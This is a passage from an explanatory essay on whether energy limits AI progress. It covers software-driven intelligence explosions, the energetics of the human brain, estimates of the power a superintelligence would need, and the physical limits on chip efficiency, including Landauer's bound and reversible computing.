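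DeepSeek tested the effect of a single method more cleanly in its trials of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. The company trained two otherwise nearly identical models, each with about 229 billion parameters, on the same 540 billion tokens, and used the method on only one. With the method, the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 44.5 to 53.7, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 72.3 to 74.0, but the score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 67.5 to 66.6. DeepSeek removed the extra component after training, so both models needed the same computation to answer.

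### Software that improves software

All these savings came from human researchers, who are few and work slowly. The strongest claim for algorithms is that AI systems could take over this work and raise capability greatly on the machines that already exist. The research group Forethought developed the argument in several papers in 2025, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar, William MacAskill and others. They call the result a software intelligence explosion. In outline, it runs:

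1. AI systems will become able to do all the research that improves AI software, including having the ideas, writing the code and running the experiments.
2. Existing computers can run enough copies of these systems to do far more research than human staff do now.
3. Better software lets the same computers run more copies, or more capable ones.
4. Each improvement adds enough research capacity to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next one.
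5. No other input, such as computing power for experiments, holds the research back.
6. Software is still far from the best that today's hardware could run.

If all six are true, capability could rise a long way, and at an accelerating rate for a time, without a new chip or power station. In the equation for effective compute, power and hardware efficiency would stay constant while algorithmic efficiency grew. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model this case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, building on earlier work by Eth and Davidson. They deliberately leave out better chips and higher spending on computing power, both of which could add to the effect.

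Whether each improvement outweighs the difficulty of the next (4) depends on what they call the returns to software research, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose the amount of research done each month rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the loop slows down even though AI systems are doing all the work.

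With *r* at 2, the doubling times add up to less than three and a half years, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite before then. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that, in general, capability grows without bound in a finite time if its growth rate is at least proportional to capability raised to some power *p* greater than 1. In the simple case above, an *r* of 2 gives a *p* of 1.5. The paper also derives limits on improvement from a site's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth, and shows when they rule out such growth. On fixed hardware, the practical question is therefore how much software can improve before it reaches one of these limits.

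*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats several of the premises as uncertain numbers, including how much faster software would improve when AI systems first took over the research (1 and 2), *r*, and the distance to the limits of software (6). That distance matters because even a very fast loop achieves little if the limit is close. The model also has to allow for diminishing returns to parallel work, since a million copies of an AI system may all have the same promising idea, and some research has to wait for other results.

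For people who think energy matters more, the best claim to dispute is that nothing else holds the research back (5). DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic and multi-token prediction by training large models with and without them. If AIs doing research also need large experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones, running more copies of them on the same machines would leave less computing power for those experiments, and electricity could limit algorithmic progress too.

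## What brains show, and whether superintelligence would need too much power

People who emphasize energy point out that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which suggests that intelligence requires a lot of it. People who emphasize efficiency reply that this is only about 20 watts, which suggests that intelligence can run on little power. Both facts are right, because the brain uses a lot of energy for a single organ but very little compared with a data centre.

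### What neurons cost

An adult's brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and an infant's uses close to half, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that most mammals use only 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8%.

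Herculano-Houzel (2011) traced the high human figure to the number of neurons in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. She compared six species, from mice to humans. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold, but the energy per neuron varied by only 40%, and a human neuron used about 5% more than a mouse's. A billion neurons use roughly 6 kilocalories a day in any of these animals, so the 86 billion in a human brain use 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts.

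This is good evidence for one premise of the energy argument, that at a given hardware efficiency more computation takes more energy. The human brain has more neurons than the mouse brain, and each one uses no less energy. But intelligence depends on more than the total number of neurons. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* notes that whales and elephants have larger brains than people but fewer neurons in the cortex, the region most closely tied to reasoning. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* adds that cognition also depends on how a brain divides into modules and how it connects them.

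In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain how our ancestors got the energy for so many neurons. Humans have a smaller gut than expected for a primate of their size, and Aiello and Wheeler argued that the energy saved on the gut went to the brain. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea on 100 species of mammal, including 23 primates. After correcting for body fat, they found that species with relatively large brains did not have smaller guts, hearts, lungs, kidneys, spleens or livers.

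Later work gives some support to a looser version. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that in one species of pipefish, females with larger brains carry less fat around their organs. But such trade-offs are hard to establish. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a reported link between brain size and mating system that changed when researchers added one variable to the analysis.

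Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, looked for the trade-off between the brain and the body as a whole. They balanced what a primate can eat in a day against what it needs:

> hours of feeding × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

M is body mass in kilograms, N is the number of neurons in billions, and both sides are in kilocalories a day. As a primate gets bigger, its energy needs grow faster than the food it can gather in an hour, so beyond some size there aren't enough hours in the day to feed itself. A gorilla already feeds for about eight hours a day and sometimes for ten. For its brain to be 2% of its body weight, it would need 122 billion more neurons and another two hours and twelve minutes of feeding a day. By the formula, a 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons would have to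 spend more than nine hours a day eating raw food. The paper concludes that our ancestors probably escaped the limit by cooking, starting with *Homo erectus*.

*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) disputes both the trade-off between body size and neurons and the claim that cooking freed humans from it. The exponent of 0.526 comes from living primates that eat mostly plants, whereas early humans also ate meat. If food per hour doesn't depend on body size, a 110-kilogram gorilla could lose 10 kilograms and support nearly twice as many neurons on the same diet. The cooking theory also fits the dates poorly, because the oldest evidence of controlled fire that Cornélio and colleagues class as strong is about 790,000 years old, and brains had by then been growing for well over a million years.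 When the researchers fed mice raw or roasted beef, the roasted beef did not provide more energy.

These objections weaken the cooking theory, but energy remains a limit. In the model of Cornélio and colleagues, the number of neurons a species can support depends heavily on how much food it finds per hour. None of this work shows that extra energy produces a better brain. By the 2012 formula, a gorilla needs about 2,800 kilocalories a day and a human about 2,200, yet the gorilla has well under half as many neurons because it uses more of its energy to maintain a larger body. The limit also came from the length of the day and the quality of the food, neither of which constrains a data centre.

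### Twenty watts

Scarce food also favoured brains that use energy efficiently. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) describes brains as balancing complex behaviour against energy use, with humans leaning towards complex behaviour and relatively high energy use. Brains save energy partly by keeping most neurons silent at any moment. According to *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016), neurons would exceed the brain's energy supply if they fired more than about three times a second on average, so no more than about 1% can fire at once. DeepSeek-V3 saves computation in a broadly similar way by using 5.5% of its parameters for each token.

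The brain uses only part of its 20 watts for computation, according to Levy and Calvert's *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021). A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. Much of the remaining energy keeps cells ready to fire.

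The 0.1-watt estimate depends on where one draws the line between computing and communicating. A year earlier, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) gave a figure twice as high and a ratio of communication to computation energy of about 20 instead of 35. A mind would need more than 0.1 watts, because neurons are useful only if they can pass on their results. Chips also need energy to move data, and *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two numbers from memory can take some 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

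By Levy and Calvert's measure, a neuron uses about 100 million times as much energy per bit as the physical ideal. The brain shows that human intelligence can run on 20 watts, but not that 20 watts is the minimum, or that engineers know how to get anywhere near it.

Any comparison of the brain with chips depends on a guess about how much the brain computes. At Sharma's figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second, the brain gets 5 × 10¹⁴ operations from each joule, 500 times as many as AI hardware at 10¹² FLOP/J. Across his range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, the brain's advantage ranges from 50 to 5,000 times.

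The range is wide because people disagree about what to count. Some count only signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Others add the processing in a neuron's branches, or slower chemical signals. Sandberg lists estimates from 10¹³ upwards, reports a median of 10¹⁸ from one collection, and had himself used 10²² to 10²⁵ "just to be on the safe side". He writes that choosing a number of operations and converting it into energy "will give you any answer you want".

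### Ten terawatts for one mind

In *What, Me Worry?*, an essay on thinking machines, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) estimated that, with the computers of the day, a machine with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of the power humanity used. The brain needs about 10 watts, so computers were a trillion times less efficient. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. Krauss saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

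He did not say how much computation he thought a brain performs. Sandberg worked backwards and found that 10 terawatts would have powered 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second on the average computer then in use, or about 10²² on graphics chips, more than most estimates of what the brain performs. Sandberg also objected that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, not every three, which alone cuts the 120 years to 63.

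Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, reports the Stanford engineer Kwabena Boahen's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. Krauss's 2015 power estimate is ten thousand times higher, even though chips had improved since 2006, so the two must have assumed very different amounts of computation in the brain. At 10¹² FLOP/J, if a synaptic event counts as one FLOP, Boahen's computer would now need 10 kilowatts.

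### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

The most detailed argument of this kind comes from two neuroscientists. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, multiply four numbers:

> 12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

A brain uses 12 watts, and computers are 2.7 × 10¹³ times less efficient by the paper's estimate. Because human progress is collective, a superintelligence has to exceed the combined intelligence of all eight billion people, and by a factor of three. The factor is three because, in the paper's analogy, a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours.

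The result is about 2% of the Sun's output. If a superintelligence need only outdo one person threefold, which they call a much more optimistic assumption, it would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, some 50 times the power humanity uses. They conclude that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with present kinds of hardware, though not impossible in principle. Like the people who expect a superintelligence to surround the Sun with collectors, they think it would need power on that scale, but the two groups disagree about whether it could ever get it.

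Stiefel and Coggan's argument depends on the factor of 2.7 × 10¹³, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. The project's simulation of 10 million cortical neurons drew 270 kilowatts and needed more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. They then multiply by about 29,000 to get the power needed to run in real time, because eight hours is about 29,000 times as long as one second.

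The paper divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10⁸, four times the correct value of 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting this gives a factor of about 6.5 × 10¹² instead of 2.7 × 10¹³, and a final answer of 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts. That is still an unattainable amount of power, so the error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

If matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and chips deliver 10¹² FLOP/J, then matching one brain requires 10 kilowatts. Three times as much computation would require 30 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens and showers running together.

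| Assumption | One brain | Three times one brain | Three times all of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan's published factor | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ W | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| The factor their inputs give | 7.8 × 10¹³ W | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain | 100 kW | 300 kW | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ W |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain | 10 kW | 30 kW | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 1 kW | 3 kW | 2.4 × 10¹³ W |

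For one brain, the corrected version of their figure is nearly eight billion times 10 kilowatts. Most of the gap arises because simulating a brain in that much detail takes about 42 million times as much computation as the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s behind the 10-kilowatt figure. The remaining factor of about 185 comes from hardware efficiency. The Blue Brain machine delivered about 5.4 × 10⁹ FLOP/J on their figures, and the AI hardware assumed here delivers about 185 times as much.

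Less detailed simulations need far less computation. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a model of 15 billion simplified neurons on 1,000 GPUs, 1,500 times as many as in the Blue Brain example. But each neuron had only 100 incoming connections, while a real one has thousands.

Some of the power requirements in the last column are still large. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, outdoing all of humanity threefold takes 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, about twelve times world energy use. If a superintelligence has to match eight billion people at once, energy is therefore a serious obstacle even on the friendlier assumption. But there is little reason to think it would have to, since people use their brains mostly to run their own separate lives, and much of that work is duplicated. Outdoing, say, ten million scientists and engineers threefold would take 300 gigawatts, ten times what the world's AI data centres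 could draw at the end of 2025. Superintelligence is usually defined as a system that greatly exceeds the best individual human, and that might need much less.

### Doing the task another way

Sandberg's reply to Krauss also applies to Stiefel and Coggan. He argues that a machine doesn't necessarily need as much energy as a person for the same mental task. In his example, sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person handles each item through billions of firing neurons, while the computer works on a compact representation of the list. A machine that thinks may likewise be able to work with something like the brain's high-level ideas and skip most of the underlying activity.

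Even a machine that copies the brain can leave out some of the detail. A standard biophysical model of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond, while a simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. If the simpler model is good enough, it saves a factor of about 90, and Sandberg thought special-purpose hardware could save another factor of 10 to 100.

The comparison can also be run in reverse. A person's brain uses 200 joules in the ten seconds it takes to add two long numbers. An AI chip at 10¹² FLOP/J can do 2 × 10¹⁴ additions with the same energy. The method used to conclude that computers are trillions of times less efficient than brains therefore also supports the opposite conclusion. Both results show how inefficiently one system imitates the other, and neither measures how much energy intelligence needs.

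Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out", and they don't think clever code can reduce it. They also think highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", because a real neuron computes with its branches, proteins and genes as well as its electrical signals. They accept that leaving out biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of a thousand, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. That is true of their estimate for all of humanity, but not of the one for three times one brain, which would fall to just under a terawatt, less than the capacity they give for American power stations.

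They compare this to an ox and a car, which do the same work when they pull the same cart the same distance. Physics fixes the work needed to pull the cart, but nothing similar fixes the number of steps needed to solve a problem. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, one can start at the top and check half a million names on average, or open the list in the middle, discard the wrong half, and repeat about twenty times. We don't know whether shortcuts that large exist for human thinking. Their premise is that no worthwhile ones do, and the paper's only evidence for this is the complexity of neurons. That complexity may matter for thought, or much of it may be what a cell needs to stay alive and send signals.

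The AI systems of 2026 make the premise very hard to defend. By the published factor, a computer would need 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts to match one human brain, so the 30 gigawatts used by all the world's AI data centres would support about a ten-thousandth of one brain's thinking. Yet those data centres answer questions from about a billion people a week, and the best models write working software and solve mathematical problems that most people couldn't begin. Sandberg noted a similar mismatch in 2015, when a single graphics chip could transcribe speech tolerably well although, by Krauss's reckoning, it should have been equivalent to a hundred-billionth of a brain. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's answer takes 0.6 watt-hours, which would run a human brain for less than two minutes, and many people would need longer than that to write the answer.

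Stiefel and Coggan could reply that none of this is intelligence equivalent to a human's. They say that success at producing text doesn't count, and they require a machine to replicate the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. They also hold that clever algorithms are not "truly intelligent". If intelligence means doing as much computation as a brain, a machine needs that much by definition. But they conclude that an AI takeover is unlikely, and a takeover would depend on what a machine could do, whether or not we called it intelligent.

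Thirty kilowatts is enough to run 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily run on that much power, because nobody yet knows which computations it would have to perform. If it needs much more than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the power goes up in proportion.

### What it costs to learn

Training a model takes energy, as does running it afterward. A 20-watt human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. A large training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 140 gigawatt-hours at 10¹² FLOP/J, or as much as about 40,000 brains use in those 20 years. DeepSeek-V3's training run was smaller, and its chips used at most 2 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to about 570 brains.

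Much of the energy gap comes from hardware. If a brain runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it performs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 20 years, so the large training run takes about 80 times as much computation as growing up. The remaining factor of 500 comes from the brain doing more operations per joule. If the brain's true rate is 10¹⁷, the model needs only 8 times as much computation, and if it is 10¹⁵, the model needs 800 times as much. We can't tell from energy use alone how much worse the model is at learning, because that depends on the brain's rate of computation, which nobody knows.

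The comparison also leaves out some of the energy used on each side. A brain needs a body, which uses five times as much energy as the brain does, and the 140 gigawatt-hours exclude the experiments and failed runs that went into developing the model. The model and the person also learn different things. The model is trained on far more text than any person could read, while the person learns to walk, cook and judge a friend's mood.

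A child also starts with a brain whose structure evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 3.5 megawatt-hours doesn't include the energy used in that process. The brains of a population of 10,000 people lasting a million years would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours, more than 12,000 times the energy of the training run. No one knows how much of this should count as learning, since most of it would have gone to keeping people alive. The model also builds on text that people wrote and methods that researchers found before training began.

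Copying makes the largest practical difference. Forty thousand people who want to learn medicine each have to study it, and when they die, others have to start again. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the available chips and electricity allow. Divided among a billion users, 140 gigawatt-hours is 140 watt-hours each, as much as a human brain uses in seven hours.

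## How much computation a joule can buy

A training run that uses 140 gigawatt-hours at 10¹² FLOP/J would use 14 gigawatt-hours on hardware ten times as efficient and 1.4 on hardware a hundred times as efficient. The more hardware efficiency can improve, the less a fixed supply of energy limits computation. How much it can improve depends on where the energy goes now and how much of that use physics requires.

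### From the socket to the transistor

The 40% share of a data centre's power that goes to GPUs comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of December 2025, which describes a site at full load. For each joule that the GPUs use, the rest of the server (ordinary processors, storage and links between chips) uses another 0.53. For each joule that the servers use, network switches and management machines use 0.14. For each joule that all this computing equipment uses, cooling, lighting and power conversion take 0.4. Multiplying these together gives

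> 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

so the site draws 2.44 joules for every joule that reaches a GPU. Cooling, lighting and conversion take about 29% of the total, the rest of the server 22%, the network 9% and the GPUs 41%.

These ratios come largely from NVIDIA's specifications for one generation of machines. Real sites vary, partly because some cooling systems are up to twice as efficient as others. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie gives a higher share for GPUs, 50% to 60% in the largest data centres. On Epoch AI's figures, eliminating every overhead would give a site only 2.4 times as much computation from the same electricity, so larger savings have to come from the chips.

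A chip often uses more energy to move a number than to do arithmetic with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives rough energy figures for CMOS, the standard technology of silicon chips. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), sending one bit across the chip takes 600, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations.

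Chips save most of the energy of fetching numbers from memory by using each number many times. NVIDIA's H100 can fetch about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers a second from its memory and perform 989 trillion operations, so it runs at full speed only if it does nearly 600 operations per number. A model answering one user does about two operations per parameter for each token. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, using each parameter they fetch for all of them.

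Faster memory can save energy even if arithmetic stays the same. NVIDIA projects that its Rubin chips, in large racks, will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. That is a vendor's best case for one model, but it is much more than the roughly twofold gain in peak operations per joule between the two generations.

Chips do arithmetic and move data by charging and discharging tiny pieces of metal and silicon. An ordinary chip represents a 1 as a charge on a transistor and its wire, and a 0 as no charge. When a 1 changes to a 0, the charge runs to ground and its energy, ½CV², becomes heat. V is the voltage and C, the capacitance, is the charge stored per volt. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but a centimetre of wire on a chip has had about the same capacitance since at least 2007. Wires have probably overtaken transistors as the main use of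 energy, according to Ho and colleagues. Halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter, but at very low voltages transistors leak current and a 1 becomes hard to tell from a 0.

### What current chips achieve

A chip's rating depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The table gives peak operations per joule for the chip alone, without cooling or other overheads.

| Chip | Power | 16-bit FLOP/J | 8-bit FLOP/J | 4-bit FLOP/J |
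|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² | not supported |
| B200 (2024) | 1,200 W | about 2 × 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹² | 8.3 × 10¹² |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ |

Specifications often include a figure twice as high for "sparse" work, in which the chip skips zeros. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion sparse 16-bit operations a second for the H100, and the table uses half of that. The B200's power and its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, and Rubin's power comes from Sharma. The B200's 16-bit speed is half of Sharma's sparse figure. His 4-bit figure for the B200 is more than twice the one calculated from NVIDIA's specifications for an eight-chip server, which explains why he finds no gain per joule between the B200 and Rubin.

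Chips doing real work run well below their peak rate. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each H100 performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a third of its peak. At 700 watts, that is 4.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J for the chip. If 41% of the site's electricity reached the GPUs, the figure for the whole site was 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J. Sharma's round figure of 10¹² FLOP/J is therefore about five times too high for H100s doing 16-bit work. It is about right for Rubin chips doing 8-bit work, which would deliver about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J for the whole site if they ran at the same third of their peak and received the same share of the electricity.

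NVIDIA's figures for a whole site work out better than this, at 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J for 16-bit arithmetic, but they assume that every chip runs at its peak speed. The company lists 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre. At 1,800 watts each, the chips alone would use 72 megawatts, leaving far less for everything else than Epoch AI's breakdown suggests it needs. Unless the overheads have fallen a lot, the chips must run below full power and may not reach their peak speed.

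Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a long-term trend in which efficiency doubles every two years. At 40% a year, a hundredfold gain takes about 14 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 1.4 = 13.7). Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated a doubling every three years, which would put a hundredfold gain at about 20 years.

Recent chips have only partly kept up with the trend, mainly by using fewer bits. At 40% a year, efficiency would have grown 3.8-fold in four years. From the H100 to Rubin, peak efficiency grew 2.7- to 3.4-fold at 8 bits but only 1.2- to 1.6-fold at 16 bits. This partly reflects NVIDIA's design choices. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA made the Blackwell Ultra chip up to 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic by sacrificing 8-bit integer and 64-bit performance.

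### The ceiling for ordinary silicon

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient ordinary silicon could become by working out the least energy a 4-bit operation might take:

> energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part is the energy for switching transistors and the second is for charging wires. They left out leakage, because it should be small in well-designed future chips. For each quantity they chose a range:

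| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire, per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The lowest number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers using about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch at once. The highest number allows for the control circuits of a practical chip. The longest wire lengths fit the industry's forecast for 2037, and the shortest are based on transistors near the smallest size that silicon's atoms allow.

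At the geometric midpoint of each range, the transistors use about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times. Their average is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, because a high value for either part is enough to make the whole operation use a lot of energy.

A simple multiplier needs about 16 times as many parts for 16-bit numbers as for 4-bit ones. The ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is therefore about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's peak efficiency. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach that ceiling around 2038, 16 years after the H100. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 28 gigawatt-hours at 10¹² FLOP/J. At the ceiling, it would take about 96 megawatt-hours, which would cost less than $10,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

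The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction, and Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* gives the range for 16-bit arithmetic as 6 × 10¹³ to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. The lower end would leave room for only a 40-fold gain over the H100, and the upper end about a thousandfold. The estimate counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy used to move data to and from main memory. A chip that still had to fetch most of its data from outside would have a lower limit.

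Other technologies might beat this estimate. It excludes chips that compute with light or continuously varying signals, chips that do arithmetic inside the memory, and machines that recover the energy of each switch instead of turning it into heat.

### The least heat for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat, whatever the machine is made of. A single gas molecule in a box can represent a bit, where the left half means 0 and the right half means 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 without knowing its value, so the molecule has to end up on the left wherever it started.

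A piston can do this by sliding from the right-hand end to the middle. The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (which relates temperature to energy), T is the temperature and V is the volume the molecule still has. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks to half gives kT ln 2. The temperature stays the same, so the molecule has no more energy than before and all of this work leaves as heat:

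> kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

At room temperature, one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The minimum energy per erasure falls in proportion to the temperature, but refrigerating a chip uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves. Computing at a lower temperature therefore saves energy overall only where the surroundings are already cold, as the universe will be in the distant future.

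A floating-point operation takes many erasures, so the gap between 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule and the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² floating-point operations per joule does not mean that chips could become 250 million times as efficient. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a chip, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, the input could have been any of three pairs of bits, so information has been lost. A multiplication passes through many such gates, and each intermediate result overwrites an earlier one.

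In the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues use, a 4-bit operation switches 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800. If every switch erased one bit using the least possible energy, a joule would be enough for about 7 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations, which is 50,000 times what the H100 achieves, rather than 250 million times. No ordinary chip could work at that minimum, because random thermal motion would constantly flip its bits. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times as much energy per bit.

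### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase any while it computes. A controlled-NOT gate, for example, takes in two bits and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying the gate again restores the original pair, so no information is lost. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear its memory. This method takes at least about twice as many steps as ordinary computation, and more memory.

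Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers its electrical charge. When a voltage changes suddenly, most of the stored energy turns into heat. If the voltage rises and falls gradually, a resonator (a circuit in which energy swings back and forth) can recover much of the energy for the next cycle. Slower changes waste less energy, but they also make the machine slower.

Hannah Earley of Vaire, a British company that is building such chips, explained the exchange to FirstPrinciples, a science website. A chip running at half the clock speed draws a quarter of the power, so two of them do the same work as one fast chip for half the power. But the owner has to buy the second chip. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so a second chip would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500. The exchange makes more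 sense if chips become much cheaper, or if a site can't get more power at any price. It also helps only with work that many chips can share, since each chain of steps takes twice as long.

Errors set another limit. A reversible machine that makes an error has to identify and correct it, then eventually erase the record of it, and erasing dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Slow, gentle switching reduces the other losses but leaves less energy to protect a bit from noise.

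Working chips are still at an early stage. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim that initial tests pointed to halving the electricity needed for many computations. Nobody outside the company had yet verified this. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, in August the company's Ice River chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If the factor is the ordinary circuit's energy divided by the new one's, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which matches the Science News figure.

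A saving of 30% equals about one year of the ordinary trend, and the test was easy. Earley told eeNews Europe, an electronics publication, that the chip's logic was deliberately simple and that the second design would aim for competitive logic. Ice River runs at 500 megahertz, compared with 1.83 gigahertz for the H100, and Vaire made it with a 22-nanometre process, several generations behind the one used for AI chips. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as a proof of concept. Vaire says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

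Reversible computing is worth taking seriously because the efficiency of ordinary chips has a ceiling. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, from an American national laboratory, argues that gains in ordinary chips will soon slow and that further progress would then require reversible logic. Ice River shows that a circuit can recover more energy than the recovery system uses, which people could reasonably have doubted. It doesn't show that a whole AI chip can do so at a useful speed and price.

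### Energy held and energy spent

If a machine erased almost nothing, energy would still limit how fast it could run. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. The time is at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. Turned around, this gives

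> steps per second ≤ 4E / h

A computer that holds one joule of energy can take at most 6 × 10³³ steps a second. The steps don't use up the energy. A pendulum also needs energy to swing, but without friction it would keep all of it. The formula therefore limits how fast a computer with a given amount of energy can run, but not how many steps that energy can support over time.

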